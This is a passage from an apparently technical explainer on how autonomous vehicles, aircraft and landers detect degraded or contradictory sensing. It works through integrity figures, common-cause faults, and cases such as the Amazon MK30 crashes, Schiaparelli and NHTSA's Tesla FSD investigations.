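Uncertainty also has two sources, one of which is much easier for a system to detect. Random noise makes repeated measurements scatter, so software can estimate the noise from the readings. Unfamiliarity with a scene may produce no scatter. Suppose a network can label an object as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a sign, and the object is a fallen tree. The network computes a score for each label, say 2, 6 and 1, and converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total, which gives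 98% for "vehicle". The three probabilities must add up to 100%, which leaves no share for "none of these". The next frame is nearly identical, so the answer barely changes. More training data on fallen trees would remove this uncertainty but not the noise in a sensor.

### Integrity in satellite navigation

Aircraft use satellite positioning to descend through cloud towards a runway, so aviation has had to define exactly how far a crew can trust a position. It calls this trust integrity, which includes the system's ability to give a timely warning when the position should not be used.

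The alert limit is the largest position error that is safe for a given operation, and regulators set it in advance. The actual error is unknown in flight, so the receiver continually calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability. If the protection level rises above the alert limit, the receiver warns the crew not to use the position for that operation. Time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding the alert limit and the warning. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning in that time. Aviation calls the resulting position hazardously misleading information.

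The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets these standards, specifies these limits for a Category I approach, in which the crew may descend to about 60 m above the runway before they have to see it. The horizontal alert limit is 40 m, and the vertical limit is 10 to 35 m, depending on the system. The time to alert is 6 seconds, during which an airliner flying at 70 m/s on a normal 3-degree path descends 22 m. The integrity risk must not exceed 2 in 10 million per approach.

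Suppose a receiver estimates that its vertical error has a standard deviation of 5 m. Receivers that use satellite-based corrections multiply this figure by 5.33 to get the protection level, which here is 27 m. They use 5.33 because an error that follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution exceeds 5.33 standard deviations only about once in 10 million. If the estimated standard deviation grows to 7 m, the protection level becomes 37 m. The table shows what can happen when the alert limit is 35 m.

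| Actual vertical error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 27 m | Normal operation |
| 30 m | 27 m | Misleading information, but not hazardous, because the error is still below 35 m |
| 40 m | 27 m | Hazardously misleading information, a silent failure |
| 10 m | 37 m | A warning, although the position is good enough |
| 40 m | 45 m | A warning, and the position is unusable |

The bound depends on the 5 m being correct. If the real standard deviation were 10 m, the receiver would still calculate a protection level of 27 m, but the error would exceed 35 m about once in 2,000 times, which is more than 2,000 times the permitted risk.

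Designers protect against this by assuming larger errors, which raises the protection level and produces more warnings. A receiver that always gave a warning would have no integrity risk, but crews could not use it to land. More warnings reduce availability, the share of the time in which crews can use the system for the operation. They can also reduce continuity, the probability that a service working at the start of an operation keeps working until the end. A warning in the last minute of an approach may force the crew to abandon the landing and climb away, which is itself risky. ICAO therefore limits the probability of an unplanned interruption to 8 in a million in any 15 seconds, and requires availability of between 99% and 99.999%.

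### When the monitor shares the fault's cause

Integrity figures as low as these usually come from multiplication. Suppose a sensor develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor misses one such fault in 1,000. Undetected faults then occur at a rate of

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour.

A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each running 10 hours a day, would have one about every 11 months.

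This calculation is valid only if the monitor is as likely to work during a fault as at any other time. Suppose that 1% of faults have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a shared power supply, a shared clock or the same wrong assumption in both programs. The monitor misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest, so it misses 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, of all faults. Undetected faults then occur 1.1 times per million hours, or about once a month for the same fleet. A better monitor would hardly help, because even if it caught all the other faults, the shared causes would still leave one undetected fault per million hours. If every fault disabled the monitor, the fleet would have about three undetected faults a day.

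The figure of one in 1,000 is therefore the part of the calculation to question. Engineers often obtain it by injecting faults and counting how many the monitor catches, but they can only inject faults they have thought of. A cause nobody thought of is also more likely to affect the sensor and the monitor together.

### Why learned perception lacks such figures

Networks of ground stations at precisely surveyed points receive the same satellite navigation signals as aircraft, so they can continuously measure errors in the signals and send out warnings. Road vehicles lack an equivalent check on their perception, because a car in traffic has no independent record of where pedestrians are to compare with its output.

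Engineers can measure a position error in metres and compare it with a limit. If a detector misses a pedestrian completely, it gives no position estimate whose error could be measured. An integrity requirement for perception would need separate limits for errors in whether an object exists, what it is, where it is and how fast it is moving. The tolerable error in each depends on what the vehicle is about to do.

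The fault rate is harder to define as well. Electronic parts fail at roughly stable rates per hour, but a neural network fails on particular inputs, and how often these occur depends on the city, the season and the time of day. Its failures also tend to repeat, because a pedestrian in a dark coat in fog looks much the same from one frame to the next. A detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss them in the next four, and every car with the same software is likely to miss them too. If the detector missed pedestrians in 1% of frames and each miss were independent, it would miss one in five frames in a row only once in 10 billion times.

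The network's own confidence can't yet replace the missing statistics. For the most overconfident points in the tests by Deng and colleagues, a protection level of 5.33 times the predicted error would cover only about a third of the actual error. A correction that works only on average isn't enough, because an integrity requirement has to hold in the vehicle's current scene. Confidence scores that only rank outputs from better to worse can help flag bad ones, but they don't give the probability that a bad output goes unflagged.

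Software updates create a further difficulty, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

### The Amazon drones that shut down in mid-air

On the morning of 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones fell to the ground four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, without hurting anyone. Both were MK30s, six-propeller drones that fly autonomously from takeoff to landing. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, states that the first drone had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad when it cut power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 m). The second cut power over a taxiway at 183 feet (56 m). Ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from 66 m hits the ground at about 130 km/h.

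The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause in case WPR25LA063 was "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces this finding. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes the NTSB as saying that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". Switching off the motors is the correct response to a real landing. The landing software received the wrong altitude as a normal value, so this was a silent failure.

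The timing alone points to a common cause. If each drone failed this way independently, on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of the second failing within four minutes of the first would have been about 1 in 150,000. Both drones had the new software, so the second could not act as a check on the first.

Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and, citing NTSB documents, that the update had made their lidar sensors more easily confused by rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The NTSB data that RecallCheck reproduces list the weather as visual meteorological conditions (VMC), a category based on visibility and distance from cloud that can include light rain. The probable cause mentions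 the software update and the altitude but not rain, so the update's role is well established while any role for rain is doubtful.

The failure was silent whether or not it was raining, but the weather affects how to classify it. If it was raining, the update had lowered a performance limit and the rain was the triggering condition, the kind of problem that ISO 21448 addresses in cars. If it was dry, the update probably contained an ordinary defect that could cause a crash without bad weather.

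Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27's software confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. At 66 m, with nothing pressing on either switch, the software would not have confirmed a landing from a false lidar reading alone. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30, which drops packages from about 13 feet instead of landing in customers' gardens. Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them.

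Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the drone now used several sensor inputs so that a single wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. She declined to explain how they work.

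An earlier accident gives Amazon's objection some support. In June 2019, an unmanned air taxi prototype built by Aurora Flight Sciences crashed at Manassas, Virginia, in clear, calm weather. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, this aircraft did have squat switches, but its software confirmed a landing if either the switches closed or the accelerometers registered a sudden spike. During an automatic landing, the airframe vibrated more strongly than in the measurements engineers had used to set the spike threshold. The software switched to ground mode, the motors dropped to idle and the aircraft fell onto the runway. The aircraft also had a radar altimeter, but the landing software didn't use it to detect the ground in that configuration.

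Squat switches therefore help only if the software requires their agreement. According to Bloomberg, the MK27's software did, so the switches probably would have kept the motors running at Pendleton. The case against removing them is strong, though it rests on anonymous sources. The new design could be just as good if its inputs fail for different reasons, but Amazon has not published enough for outsiders to judge. If dust or rain can cause errors in two of the inputs at once, counting them as separate checks would repeat the error in the 1% example above.

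Amazon paused its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 and told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were "not the primary reason". In a post about the pause, Amazon said that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, give a wrong height above the ground, but that it had never had a safety issue with the sensor. That may be accurate for dust and for customer deliveries, but the post doesn't mention that a wrong altitude had destroyed or damaged two test drones a few weeks before the pause, which is the best evidence of how serious such an error can be.

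On 12 March 2025, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved a test plan that covered updates to the altitude sensing, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, and deliveries resumed that spring. The later accidents FLYING describes were collisions with a crane in Arizona and a cable in Texas. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports another collision in November 2026, when a drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit. None of these accounts describes motors shutting down in mid-air because of a false landing signal.

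### Right by luck, and flagged without effect

Some cases fit the two-by-two table badly. A frozen angle-of-attack vane in steady cruise falls under normal operation, because its output is correct and unflagged. But the output is correct only because the true angle happens to equal the frozen one.

The aviation definitions handle this better because integrity risk is a probability, not a judgment of a single reading. The error is zero, so the crew don't have misleading information yet. But the reading no longer depends on the airflow, and the chance of a large error when the aircraft slows down is far above the permitted level, so for safety purposes the vane has already failed. Luck also distorts test results, since a thousand hours of correct readings in steady cruise would not show whether the vane can still turn.

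The opposite problem arises when a flag exists but no part of the system acts on it properly. The clearest example is Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) lost on Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) sets out the findings of the official inquiry.

Schiaparelli had gyroscopes to track its orientation and a radar to measure its distance from the ground. When its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung too fast for the gyroscopes to measure, and the inertial unit correctly raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the navigation software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was swinging back and forth. The designers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. At 150 degrees per second, for example, the added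 error is about 2 degrees after 15 milliseconds and 165 degrees after 1.1 seconds. The actual error was about 165 degrees, so the software estimated that the lander was almost upside down.

The inquiry found no malfunction in the inertial unit. The unit had worked correctly outside its measuring range, during a motion the designers should have expected.

The radar then began measuring the distance to the ground, also correctly. To convert this distance into a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km became a height of about −3.6 km, which is below the surface of Mars.

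The software detected a disagreement between the radar and inertial data that lasted more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from a radar error, but they had also decided that landing without the radar was impossible. After the time limit, the software therefore used the radar data anyway, together with the false orientation. Because the calculated height was negative, it released the parachute and fired the thrusters for only three seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned firing time as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

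In the table, this counts as a flagged failure, yet the Schiaparelli lander crashed just as it would have with no check at all. The software that controlled the parachute and thrusters received a height with no usable warning attached. It makes more sense to call an output flagged only if a warning reaches the part of the system that uses the output and can change what that part does. By that test, Schiaparelli's failure was silent, even though the software had registered it.

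There was a case for using the radar despite the failed check, since rejecting it would also have meant a crash. The mistake was to treat a disagreement between two sources as proof against one of them. The lander calculated a height below ground, and it received radar echoes from the surface while its antennas were supposedly pointing at the sky. Both were impossible, and either would have shown that the estimated orientation was wrong. The inquiry concluded that the lander could potentially still have landed safely by using the radar data to work out which way was down.

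## How a system can tell that it sees badly

Degradation detection means recognising that perception has become unreliable. A car in traffic cannot check its state estimate against the true state, so it uses indirect evidence, such as a part of the image that stays still while the car moves, or a mapped road sign that the camera should have detected by now but has not.

### Dirt on the lens and fog in the air

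When a car moves, the image of the road moves too, but a patch of mud on the lens keeps covering the same pixels. A blocked-lens check divides the image into tiles and measures how much each tile changes from frame to frame and how much fine detail it contains. Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft blotch. If a tile stays blurred and unchanged through ten seconds of driving, something is probably covering that part of the lens. The same check catches a camera that keeps sending the same frame, because no tile changes while the wheels turn.

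The check does not work in a parked car. It also has trouble with clear sky and unlit road at night, which look smooth and unchanging even through a clean lens. A thin, uniform film of dirt is even harder to detect because it lowers contrast across the whole image and leaves no blotch. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) lists similar reasons why it is difficult to monitor a camera from its own images. Degradation can grow gradually, affect only part of the image or have several causes at once, and researchers struggle to label enough real examples to train a monitor.

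Fog leaves the lens clean, so software has to estimate the visibility instead. It can calculate the extinction coefficient b from how contrast fades with distance R, which follows exp(−bR). Lane markings are convenient for this because the same paint appears on the same asphalt at many distances. Suppose one marking is 50 units brighter than the road at 20 m, and another is 20 units brighter at 50 m. The difference has fallen by a factor of 2.5 over 30 m, so b = ln 2.5 / 30, or about 0.031 per metre, and the visibility is about 98 m.

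This method assumes that the two markings would look alike in clear air. If the farther one is worn and only 40 units brighter than the road on a clear day, the software calculates a visibility of about 400 m and falsely reports mist. Glare causes the opposite error. It does not change the difference in brightness between paint and asphalt, so the software can report clear air while glare hides a pedestrian.

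A lidar can measure fog from the light that the droplets send back. After a correction for distance, the fog's echo weakens with distance R as exp(−2bR), so software can calculate b from how quickly the echo weakens. With b at 0.03, it falls by 45% between 5 m and 15 m. This method works at night and needs no lane markings. But if the lidar reports only its strongest echoes, the software can do little more than count the points in the air near the car, and a truck's spray or exhaust produces such points too. The measurement also covers only the air close to the sensor, so a car at 30 m/s could be three seconds from a fog bank and still measure clear air.

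### Comparing the readings with a map or a prediction

Many driverless cars carry a map that includes signs, poles and kerbs. Their software can calculate which signs should be in view and count how many of them the detector finds. Suppose a camera normally detects 95% of mapped signs at 80 m. If each detection were independent, the camera would miss four or more signs out of ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so a result that low suggests something is wrong.

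Comparing the number of road signs a car detects with the number on its map can reveal poor perception whatever the cause. Fog, glare, a dirty lens and a faulty software update all reduce the count. However, a low count may not mean that the car sees badly, because one truck can hide several signs at once, and roadworks can make the map out of date. Signs are also large and reflective, which makes them much easier to detect than a person in a dark coat, so a full count doesn't show that the car would detect a pedestrian at the same distance.

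Where there is no map, the system can test each new measurement against its own prediction. In the first section's example, the filter predicted a pedestrian at 38.6 m with a standard error of 1 m, and the sensor then measured 38.0 m with a standard error of 0.5 m. The difference, −0.6 m, is the residual. If both stated errors are right, the residual should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 m. Dividing one by the other gives the normalised residual:

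(38.0 − 38.6) / 1.12 = −0.54.

A value between −1 and 1 is unremarkable. If the sensor had measured 45 m, the normalised residual would have been 5.7, a value that would almost never occur by chance.

With a limit of three standard deviations in either direction, the test rejects about one good reading in 370. At ten readings per second, this causes a false rejection about every 37 seconds for each tracked object, so engineers usually discard a single odd reading and treat only several in a row as a sign of degradation.

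The test catches jumps well but slow drifts poorly. Suppose a spoofer shifts a car's satellite-derived position sideways by 1 m every second. If the filter gives each new reading 80% of the weight, as in the pedestrian example, its estimate follows the false signal so closely that the residual settles at 0.125 m, or 0.11 standard deviations. After ten seconds the estimate is about 10 m off, and the test has not detected the drift. More accurate inertial sensors make drifts much easier to catch because they let the filter give each satellite reading less weight. At a weight of 5%, the residual would grow towards 2 m, or 3.9 standard deviations, and the test would catch the drift in about three seconds.

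Software can also add up the evidence from many small residuals and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this idea to the predicted paths of other road users. As the real paths become known, the monitor checks for a change in how the prediction errors behave. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) points out that a stricter limit on false alarms makes detection slower.

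In theory, the best possible test on independent readings needs roughly ln(N)/D readings to detect a change, where N is the average number of readings between false alarms and D measures how clearly one reading separates the two conditions. If the errors are normally distributed and their mean shifts by one standard deviation, D is 0.5. At ten readings per second, a monitor with one false alarm an hour takes about 2.1 seconds to detect the shift, and a monitor with one false alarm in 100 hours takes about 3.0 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels about 28 m during the extra delay of just under a second.

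Residuals exist only for objects that the system is tracking, so a pedestrian whom the detector has never found cannot set off this alarm.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar scenes

A detector's confidence scores are the easiest evidence to obtain because the network already produces them. They are calibrated if they match the actual success rate, so that about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 80% contain a real object. Engineers test this by grouping labelled examples by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that was correct.

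A common correction is to divide all of a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. In the earlier fallen-tree example, the scores 2, 6 and 1 gave 98% for "vehicle". Dividing them by 2 reduces this to 82%, and dividing by 3 to 69%. The order of the labels stays the same. Engineers choose the constant that best fits a set of labelled images, so the correction is reliable only in conditions like those in the images.

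*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reviews earlier tests of such repairs. In one, recalibration cut the calibration error on images with simulated fog from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another, a detector trained on one set of driving images and tested on a different one missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of its boxes were wrong. Confidence scores could have helped only with the wrong boxes, because a missed object has no box and so no score.

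Monitors for unfamiliar inputs, or out-of-distribution detectors, measure how far an input differs from the training data. Some use information lost when the network converts its raw scores into probabilities. A familiar car might produce raw scores of 3, 12 and 2, and the fallen tree 2, 6 and 1. The network classifies both as "vehicle" with a probability of about 98% or more, although the tree's scores are much weaker overall. A standard measure of their overall strength, the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each score, is 12.0 for the car and 6.0 for the tree, so an alarm triggered by values below 9 would flag only the tree. Other monitors compare the network's internal description of an image with those of its training images and raise an alarm if even the nearest ones are far away. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies runtime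 monitoring to camera-based aircraft landing.

A system can perceive an unfamiliar scene well. A carnival float may look like nothing in the training data and still be easy to avoid. In the tests by Yang and Bos, lidar detectors found cars better as snowfall increased, so an alarm for unusual snow would have gone off while car detection was improving. Such an alarm may also fail to go off when the system misses a small piece of debris on an ordinary road, because the debris barely changes the image as a whole.

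Engineers can also run several networks on the same image and measure how much their answers differ. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses such an ensemble to find conditions that make perception unstable. Of the weather settings tested, fog density and the height of the sun affected detection most. In one scenario with a partly hidden stop sign, recognition came so late that a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) might not have been able to stop in time. Networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, so this method can miss errors.

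### A test in fog and at night

Taylor and colleagues measured what happens when a detector keeps its settings as the weather changes. They used YOLOv8x, from the same family as the detector that Panwar and colleagues tested in simulated fog. They varied only the confidence threshold, below which the software discards a detection, and aimed to miss at most 20% of the objects in an average image.

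The method chooses the highest threshold that meets this target on a set of labelled images, with a small margin that depends on the size of the set. With 100 images, for example, the measured share of missed objects may be at most 19.2%. The guarantee covers new images only if they were taken in the same conditions as the labelled ones. The fog results below come from DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real photographs of traffic in bad weather, and the night results come from BDD100K, a much larger collection of driving images.

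| Conditions | How the threshold was set | Objects missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | One threshold for all bad weather | 25% | not given |
| Fog, rain, snow or sand | Separately for each | about 19% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| Night | On clear days | 28% to 36% | not given |
| Night | Separately for night conditions | within the 20% target | 43 to 117 |

A tracker can remove many false boxes because they do not persist from frame to frame, but more than 40 false boxes per image is far too many for a planner to act on. The target is also loose, since a detector can meet it while missing one object in five.

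A car can use separate thresholds only if it can identify the current conditions. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog, so a car using only those estimates could not reliably select the threshold for fog.

### Where to set the alarm

Each of these methods produces a number, such as a visibility in metres or a normalised residual, and engineers must choose the value that triggers an alarm. Suppose a monitor produces a score once a minute that averages 0 when perception is good and 4 when it is degraded, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. At a threshold of 2.33, the monitor detects 95% of the degraded minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the good ones.

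Even with figures this good, most of the monitor's alarms can be false, because perception is rarely degraded. Suppose it is degraded in one minute out of 1,000. In 100,000 minutes of driving, 100 are degraded, and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other 99,900 minutes, or 999 times. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%. The car gives a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes, while real degradation occurs about once in 17 hours.

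Raising the threshold makes the alarms more believable but leaves more of the real degradation undetected:

| Threshold | Degraded minutes caught | Good minutes with a false alarm | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 3.0 | 84% | 0.13% | 38% |
| 3.7 | 62% | 0.01% | 85% |

Better information about the circumstances helps without this sacrifice. A car can calculate the position of the sun from the date, the time and its own location, and it can receive weather reports. When it is driving towards a low sun, where perhaps one minute in ten is degraded, 91% of the same monitor's alarms are correct at the same threshold of 2.33. The percentage is higher only because degradation is more common in these conditions.

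Whether an alarm that is true 9% of the time deserves a response depends on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability of danger, Cf the cost of responding when there is none (a false alarm) and Cm the cost of failing to respond when there is (a miss). Responding costs (1 − p) × Cf on average, and carrying on costs p × Cm. Responding is the cheaper choice when

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm).

Suppose that a miss is 100 times as bad as slowing down slightly for no reason. The car should then slow down whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, so an alarm that is true 9% of the time easily justifies slowing down. Pulling over for no reason might be 20 times as bad as slowing down for no reason. The threshold for pulling over would then be 20/120, or about 17%, and the same alarm would not justify it. Taylor and colleagues use the same rule to decide which boxes to keep. They write the threshold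 as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss.

The rule needs a calibrated probability, which is hard to get for the reasons above. The costs are also less fixed than the formula implies. Cm should count only the harm a response could still prevent, so an alarm half a second before a collision is worth very little. Each false alarm can also make the next true one less effective, as happened when airline crews switched off their terrain warnings after spoofing.

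### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect when its perception is degraded. It opened investigation PE24031, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), in October 2024. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars and four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

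In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency had also narrowed the alleged defect, which in 2024 was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the defect as the degradation detection system failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

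Tesla developed its system for detecting impaired camera visibility when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An alert at the last moment is little more useful than no alert, because a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking hard at 7 m/s² needs 64 m to stop, plus the distance it covers before the driver reacts.

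Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. This is weak support for the update, because those three crashes might still have happened, and the other six would remain in any case. NHTSA's concern covers both the original system and the updated version.

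A failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes without knowing how often these cars drove into glare or fog and how often the alert came in time. NHTSA also believes the count may be too low for part of the period, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying such crashes consistently. The agency planned to examine six more recent incidents.

In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for much of the missing information. It requested the confidence value that triggers each alert, counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detection software, and how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as a large number of false alarms, but the change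 made the alert easier to overlook. The reported circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

The same letter mentions an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already given it to NHTSA, and the agency now wants the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* argues that it almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss, but that is a guess from the title.

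Tesla says publicly that its cameras cope with these conditions. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asks about glare, fog and dust, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, answers that glare "does not blind the camera". He says Tesla uses "direct photon count", which means that the driving software receives the sensor's raw readings and bypasses the processing that normally turns them into a picture. He says a car can then drive almost straight at the sun, and that in fog it can see as well as the average person or slightly better.

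Musk's claim is partly plausible. Ordinary image processing does discard detail in very bright and very dark areas, and a network that works from raw readings can use that detail. But raw readings cannot restore what a saturated pixel failed to record, or remove the random fluctuation that scattered sunlight adds. Musk gave no measurements. Even if the cameras did capture more, that would not answer NHTSA's question of whether the system notices when they no longer capture enough. The next section covers the separate dispute over whether cameras alone are sufficient.

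Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in mid-October, describes the investigation as still under way. In early December 2026 there was no sign of a published answer, a recall or a decision to close the case.

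### The investigation of needless braking

In February 2022 NHTSA also began investigating Tesla for the opposite error, which drivers call phantom braking. Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 had braked for no visible reason while driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 complaints and about 416,000 cars when the case opened. By May, NHTSA (2022) had 758 complaints.

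NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 and announced the closure on 2 July, the date of its letter about "Radar Saves Us". By then the case covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 in all without duplicates. That is about one complaint or report for every 27 cars, and none involved a crash or an injury.

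In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the asphalt. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 3.4 m/s², roughly half the rate of hard braking, and a following car that keeps its speed gets nearly 7 m closer in that time.

NHTSA said it closed the case because the cars stayed in their lanes, the gap to the vehicles behind them did not shrink enough to cause a collision, and the demonstrated hazard was low. It also cited software updates that Tesla had released in February and March 2022 to address the problem, and said incidents had become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports the same figures. NHTSA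 added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

The two cases fit the assumption that a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, since 25,900 reports of needless braking included no known injuries, while nine crashes in poor visibility included a death. But they don't give a ratio for the formula, because the cars, years and counting methods differ, and the needless braking came from driver assistance reacting to a danger that wasn't there, not from a false alarm about the cameras. Some of Tesla's data did match the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, when the company also introduced its degradation detection system.

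A company that receives thousands of complaints about needless braking has a strong reason to make its software less sensitive, but doing so can make the software miss more real dangers. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for a list of every FSD update since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility, along with any effect on the number of dangers missed.

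## What to do when sensors contradict each other

Two sensors contradict each other when their readings of the same thing at the same moment cannot both be right, even allowing for their stated errors. Suppose a lidar puts a pedestrian at 38 m with a standard error of 0.5 m, and a camera puts the same pedestrian at 41 m with a standard error of 4 m. These errors typically produce a difference of about √(0.5² + 4²), or 4 m, so the 3 m gap is not a contradiction. A radar reading of 60 m with a standard error of 0.5 m would contradict the lidar, because the two readings would be 22 m apart when their errors typically produce a difference of about 0.7 m.

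The radar may also have detected a different object, such as a parked car behind the pedestrian. Software has to decide whether two readings belong to the same object before it compares them, and a mistake in that decision can create a contradiction or hide one.

A missing detection is harder to interpret. Suppose the camera makes it 80% likely that a pedestrian is ahead, but the lidar detects nothing there. In clear air, the lidar might detect 99% of pedestrians at that distance and report one falsely 1% of the time when none is present. The missing detection then lowers the probability of a pedestrian from 80% to about 4%. In dense fog, the lidar might detect only 10% of pedestrians. With the same false-detection rate, the probability would fall only to about 78%. The lidar therefore contradicts the camera in clear air but provides little evidence against it in fog. Software that used the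 clear-air detection rate in fog could dismiss a real pedestrian.

### Voting, and causes that sensors share

With three sensors, the simplest way to settle a contradiction is a majority vote. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

When three sensors vote, the majority is wrong if at least two sensors are wrong and agree with each other. Independent errors often produce different wrong readings, so all three sensors disagree and the system can at least flag the result as uncertain.

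If a common cause makes all the sensors wrong together 0.1% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority among three sensors rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0003, or about 0.13%. The common cause is ten times rarer than an ordinary sensor error, yet it accounts for more than three quarters of the wrong votes. Using five sensors would cut the chance of a wrong majority from independent errors from 0.03% to 0.001%, but the total would still be about 0.10%.

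The beta factor is the fraction of a sensor's failures that it shares with other sensors, about 9% in this example. Above a certain number of sensors, reducing this fraction is the only improvement that matters much. Identical sensors tend to have a high beta factor because they share a design, a maintenance team and the weather. In 2009, for example, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447. Shared causes also tend to make sensors give the same wrong value, which makes the wrong majority look convincing.

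### Other ways to choose a value

Most sensors output numbers, so designers often use the middle of three readings instead of a vote. This method doesn't require a threshold for disagreement, and one extreme reading cannot move the result far. The table compares it with three other rules, using readings of an aircraft's angle of attack. A high angle means the wing is close to losing lift. The readings are invented but resemble those in the accidents below.

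| Rule | One sensor spikes: 2°, 2°, 50° (true angle 2°) | Two sensors freeze: 4°, 4°, 12° (true angle 12°) |
|---|---|---|
| Average all three | 18° | 6.7° |
| Take the middle value | 2° | 4° |
| Reject the outlier, average the rest | 2° | 4° |
| Take the most dangerous value | 50° | 12° |

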